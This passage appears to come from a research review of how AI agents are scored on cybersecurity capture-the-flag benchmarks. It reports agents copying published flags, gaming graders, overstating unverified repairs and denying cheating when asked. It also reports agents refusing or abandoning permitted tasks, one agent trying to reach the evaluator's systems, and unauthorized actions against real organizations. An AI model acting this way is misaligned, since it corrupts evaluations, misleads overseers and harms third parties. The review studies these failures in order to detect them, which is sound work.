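| Successful combinations of agent, app and type of attack | 36 of 125 (28.8%) | 41 of 125 (32.8%) |
| Distinct flaws found | 12 | 17 |

Having the source code made little difference to how often the agents succeeded. They succeeded five more times with it, which could easily be due to chance. It made more difference to the variety of flaws they found. They found seven flaws only with the source code and two only without it.

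The agents without source code still had tools that reconstruct readable code from a finished app. Those with source code also received an unscrambled app and unrestricted internet access, which could account for some of their additional finds. The two Claude agents had the same success rate with and without source code, but they refused to continue in many of their runs, so they may have had less chance to benefit from it.

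A description of the flaw therefore seems to help an agent more than a clearer view of the code. Anthropic's test on logic bugs is consistent with this, since code review found almost twice as many when the model was given the rule the code broke. However, these comparisons involve different models and tasks. A description also reveals part of the answer, and nobody can supply one when searching for unknown flaws.

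## What a success rate can hide

An automatic check usually covers only the final result of a run. In a capture-the-flag task, it compares the submitted flag with the correct one. A match counts as a success whether the agent attacked the target or simply found the flag in a file. An agent can therefore skip the phases the task was designed to test and still raise the success rate. A run can also count as a failure when the agent hardly attempted the task.

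### Solving a task without the intended attack

In 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), searched the center's past evaluation records for undeserved successes. They call it "solution contamination" when the agent finds information that gives away the answer, and "grader gaming" when it passes the automatic check without doing the intended task.

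CAISI found contamination in Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from past hacking competitions, where a flag had mistakenly been left in a configuration file that agents could open. CAISI also found grader gaming in CVE-Bench, which uses known flaws in server software. In one task, the agent was supposed to use a particular flaw to make a server stop responding. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until it went down, and the check recorded a success. In at least 4.8% of CAISI's CVE-Bench runs, the agent was credited with a success that bypassed the intended flaw.

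Agents with web access can also raise their success rate by looking up existing solutions. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) added web search to an agent, and the agent's success rate on old puzzles rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. They counted 71 attempts to use existing solutions, and in 63 of these the agent copied a flag directly. In one run, it installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained every answer.

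Agents also took shortcuts when a task was broken. Milner and colleagues describe two runs that counted as solved even though the agent never reached its target. In one, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it was supposed to analyze. It called the puzzle "well-known" and produced the correct flag from memory. In the other, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target website, so it read the flag in the solution published in the competition organizers' public code repository.

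### Where the flags came from

CTF-ABACUS, the tool that labels each step of a run with a phase, also finds the point where the flag first appears. If the agent had already carried out a real attack on the target by then, the flag counts as the result of a demonstrated exploit. Milner and colleagues traced 1,056 flags this way:

| Origin of the flag | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated exploit | 770 | 72.9% |
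| Worked out in the agent's reasoning, as a person confirmed | 115 | 10.9% |
| Exposed by the target, with no demonstrated exploit | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled from training or looked up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

An agent can sometimes solve a cipher by reasoning alone, so the second row isn't really a list of shortcuts. The last three rows cover the flags with neither an observed attack nor a sound derivation, which are 16.2% of the total. Most of these flags were exposed, so the designers could remove many of the shortcuts by fixing the puzzles.

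Between 62% and 87% of recovered flags followed a demonstrated exploit, depending on the benchmark. Cybench had the lowest share, and agents also recovered the fewest flags on it, so a difficult benchmark doesn't necessarily give better evidence of skill.

Of the runs with a demonstrated exploit, 89% reached the exploitation phase, compared with 42% of the shortcut runs. This difference partly follows from the definition, since a judge can call a solve genuine only after finding an attack. The 89% is not 100% because an attack during vulnerability analysis can also count.

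The reporting phase is a less circular sign because it isn't used to decide whether a solve is genuine. It appeared in 24.8% of runs with unsupported flags and 1.8% of runs with a demonstrated exploit. The same pattern held in 16 of 20 comparisons between runs on the same puzzle (p = 0.012), so differences between puzzles are unlikely to explain it.

Agents recovered flags from 196 puzzles. In 40.3% of these, some recoveries followed a demonstrated exploit and others did not. Only five puzzles exposed the flag to all six models. Whether a puzzle tests exploitation therefore depends partly on how the agent approaches it, so discarding a few bad puzzles would not solve the problem.

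### What happens to the scores

When Milner and colleagues gave credit only for demonstrated exploits, every model's score fell by 17.4 to 22.6%, which appear to be percentage points. The 1,388 usable runs produced 1,056 flags (a 76% success rate) and 770 demonstrated exploits (55%), a drop of about 21 points. Giving credit for the 115 confirmed derivations, in which agents worked out the answer legitimately, would raise the lower rate to 64% and remove about two-fifths of the drop.

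The models' ranking also changed. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60, where 1 would mean the same order. On individual benchmarks it ranged from −0.06 for Hack The Box puzzles to 0.88 for Cybench. With only six models, a few small changes among close scores can produce a low correlation. The size of the correction depended much more on the benchmark than on the model, so the results don't show that any one model ranked where it did because of shortcuts.

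*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) found much larger differences between models. The researchers gave 22 models web search and 23 Cybench puzzles of medium difficulty. With no rule against shortcuts, 78 of the 210 successful runs (37.1%) included a search for a published solution or an attempt to find the flag in the test environment's own files. The average success rate was 41.5%, but it falls to 26.1% if those runs are counted as failures. GPT-5.4 solved ten puzzles, only two of them without a shortcut attempt. The researchers counted a shortcut attempt even if it didn't supply the flag, so some of the 78 runs may have succeeded without the shortcut.

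Removing these runs can also make a model look weaker than it is. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 puzzles, 8 of them cleanly. When instructed to solve the puzzles legitimately, it solved 20, all cleanly, so it had evidently taken shortcuts on puzzles it could solve without them. Across all models, the same instruction raised the average rate of clean solves from 26.1% to 36.0%.

With a stricter warning, the number of successes that included a shortcut attempt fell to 11, but eight models still had at least one. Each model attempted each puzzle only once per set of instructions, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone could change a model's result by about four puzzles.

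### Why simple detectors fail

Reconstructing a whole run is laborious, so Milner and colleagues tested whether a simpler check would work. One detector found the command that first produced the flag and classified it by keywords. It marked 28.2% of the flags from demonstrated exploits as suspicious and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it barely distinguished between the two groups. Even a routine command such as `strings`, which prints the readable text in a program file, can be legitimate analysis in one run and a shortcut in another.

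Summaries of a run were little better at separating genuine solves from shortcuts. The researchers measured this by AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The mix of tools an agent used gave AUCs between 0.49 and 0.59, and the best single feature reached 0.617.

A model that reads the whole run can consider the order of events, but it can miss things. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overlooked shortcuts buried in transcripts of more than 100 messages. They added a search for suspicious patterns, had the judge reconsider any disagreements between its verdict and the search, and left the remaining cases to a person.

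The judges in CTF-ABACUS had no reference solutions, so they had to infer where a real attack began. Human reviewers disagreed with them on 6.5% of genuine solves and 13.3% of exposures. If those rates held for all the flags, about 50 of the 770 genuine solves and 20 of the 151 exposures would be mislabeled, and the share of demonstrated exploits would fall from 72.9% to about 70%. The sample of 92 cases is too small for a precise correction. Milner and colleagues also note that on very easy puzzles, even a person can't always tell an exploit from a shortcut.

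The Claude and GPT judges produced similar results, but they could still share the same mistakes.

### Memorization

A model may have seen a puzzle's solution or a flaw's repair during training. Milner and colleagues found only nine flags that agents had recalled outright, but their method can't detect subtler help from training, because an agent that remembers which attack works and then carries it out leaves much the same record as one that discovers the attack itself.

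Lee and colleagues entered agents in live competitions, whose solutions were not yet public. Three models in two harnesses solved an average of 6.3% of the live puzzles, compared with 14.4% of puzzles from 2017 to 2023. Every combination of model and harness did worse on the live puzzles.

The live puzzles may simply have been harder. Ratings from a competition-tracking website suggest the difficulty was similar, but each rating covers a whole competition, so it is only a rough guide to individual puzzles. The researchers call their evidence for memorization suggestive rather than conclusive.

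They also told two of the models not to use any knowledge of the particular puzzle from training. Successes on the old puzzles fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. Some of that drop could be chance, and the instruction may also have discouraged the models from using legitimate general knowledge. The three models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now old, so the size of either effect may differ for current models.

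Shi and colleagues found no significant sign of memorization in CyberGym-E2E. They compared completion rates for flaws that became public before and after each model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends:

| Model and spending limit | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, $10 | 19.4% | 18.8% |
| Opus 4.5, no limit | 34.2% | 34.8% |
| GPT-5.2, $10 | 21.7% | 13.0% |

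The comparison could easily have missed a real effect. Shi and colleagues don't give the number of flaws after the cutoff, but the published rates and p-values are consistent with about 69 for Opus 4.5 and 46 for GPT-5.2. With so few flaws, the test would reliably detect only a drop of roughly 12 to 16 percentage points or more. GPT-5.2's rate fell by 8.7 points, a relative drop of two-fifths, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.16 or 0.19, depending on the test).

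The completion rate is also probably a less sensitive test of memory than the fourth check, which shows whether the agent's repair stops the archived crash. Memory of a published flaw should help most with finding that particular flaw, but an agent can complete the task by finding any flaw. The published comparison doesn't use the fourth check.

The two studies can both be right, because a short flag with a published walkthrough is probably easier to remember than an input that crashes a particular version of a program. The results for Opus 4.5 are some evidence against a very large effect on end-to-end tasks, but a moderate one remains possible.

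### Agents that overstate their results

An agent's final report can be wrong even when the run is scored correctly. In failed CyberGym-E2E runs, agents sometimes claimed repairs they hadn't verified or played down failed checks, which Shi and colleagues call "capability misrepresentation" and "selective reporting". They don't report how often either occurred, and they sampled only Opus 4.5 runs, so the results can't show whether other models do this more or less often.

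These claims did not raise the success rate, because separate checks tested each repair and the agents couldn't edit the test files. A developer who uses an agent without such checks has less protection, because the agent's report may be all they read before accepting a repair.

Asking an agent whether it cheated isn't a reliable check. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests in which every model attempted a prohibited or out-of-scope shortcut in some of its runs. For GPT-5.4, the rate was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When asked afterward, the models didn't consistently acknowledge the shortcuts, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the shortcuts either. The institute used a model to find the shortcuts and expects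 it missed some, so the true rates may be higher.

### Failures that don't show a lack of ability

The opposite error is to treat every failed run as evidence that the model couldn't do the task. AISI examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each attempted 71 private AISI capture-the-flag tasks ten times. The models, which AISI identifies only by codes, came from two developers and were released between February 2024 and May 2025.

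One model, B4, refused to work on the task in about 30% of its attempts. AISI noticed these runs because they were unusually long, at around 800 messages. About 95% of B4's messages in these runs were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", which it usually entered into the tool for submitting flags. B4 used that tool 60,000 times across 710 attempts.

These refusals make B4's score hard to interpret. Suppose a model succeeds in 21% of all attempts but refuses 30% of them. Its success rate in the attempts it doesn't refuse is 21 ÷ 70, or 30%. It might still score below 30% overall if it never refused, because it may refuse the hardest tasks most often. For another model, B5, 31% of the transcripts contained a warning that the request violated the developer's usage policy.

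Other models, including A1, B2 and B3, began the task and then gave up. They stopped using their tools, declared the task impossible or told the user what to do next. In one message, which began "My dearest friend", A1 blamed its failure on missing program files. Long messages like this tended to appear when the models were making fewer tool calls.

AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports that two of the agents used a tool in less than half of their messages, although the harness instructed them to use one in every message. Two reasoning models from one developer hardly used their reasoning mode, even though AISI had set reasoning effort to high. Different instructions or another harness might have produced better results, but AISI did not rerun the tasks to find out.

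The two newest models rarely gave up this way, so early stopping may be less of a problem now. Refusals still affect newer evaluations. In the Android tests, for example, the Claude agents often declined to continue.

Sometimes an agent fails because the task is broken. Lee and colleagues found that 26 of the 210 puzzles in an established benchmark needed changes because of problems such as missing files or faulty setup. AISI once ran a cyber evaluation that it had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model kept looking for a workaround and tried to reach AISI's own systems by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert. A score of zero would not have shown that the task was broken or that the model had attempted an intrusion.

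### What evaluators can record

Much of the missing information is already in the transcript. Evaluators can extract it and publish it alongside the success rate:

| What to record | What it helps a reader judge |
|---|---|
| Successes with and without a shortcut | How much of the score depends on exposed or published answers |
| Where the flag or crash first appears, and the steps before it | Whether the agent demonstrated the intended attack |
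| The furthest phase reached in each failed run | Where the agent got stuck |
| Refusals, early stops, tool errors and limits reached | Whether a failure reflects a lack of ability |
| Actions outside the permitted scope | Whether the agent kept to the rules |
| Internet access, tools, instructions, budget and number of attempts | Whether two scores are comparable |

An agent's out-of-scope actions can matter more than its score. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) quotes an AISI report on a challenge that the institute ran 122 times. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

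Simple software is enough for some of these records. *Transect* (2026) describes a tool for reviewing long runs. The tool separates scanners that use a language model to make judgments from those that work without one. A simple scanner can count tool errors, but refusals are harder to detect. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) searched Cybench transcripts for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" and missed clear refusals that used different wording. They then had a model sort each run into one of four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal.

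Evaluators also need to measure how often the judging model is wrong. Dubois and colleagues recommend that people label a sample of runs without seeing the model's answers. The sample should include runs the model did not flag, because checking only flagged runs would not reveal what it missed. Evaluators should repeat this test whenever they change the judging model.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that reviewer models were more reliable when given the intended solution to each task. CAISI also encourages evaluators to publish transcripts. When researchers discovered a loophole in a popular software-repair benchmark, they could use published transcripts to see how it had affected earlier scores.

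Such a review is fairly cheap. AISI paid about £30 to have a model check 90 failed runs for one feature, such as a refusal. At that rate, checking all 6,390 runs would cost about £2,100 per feature, and probably less, because the successful runs were generally shorter.
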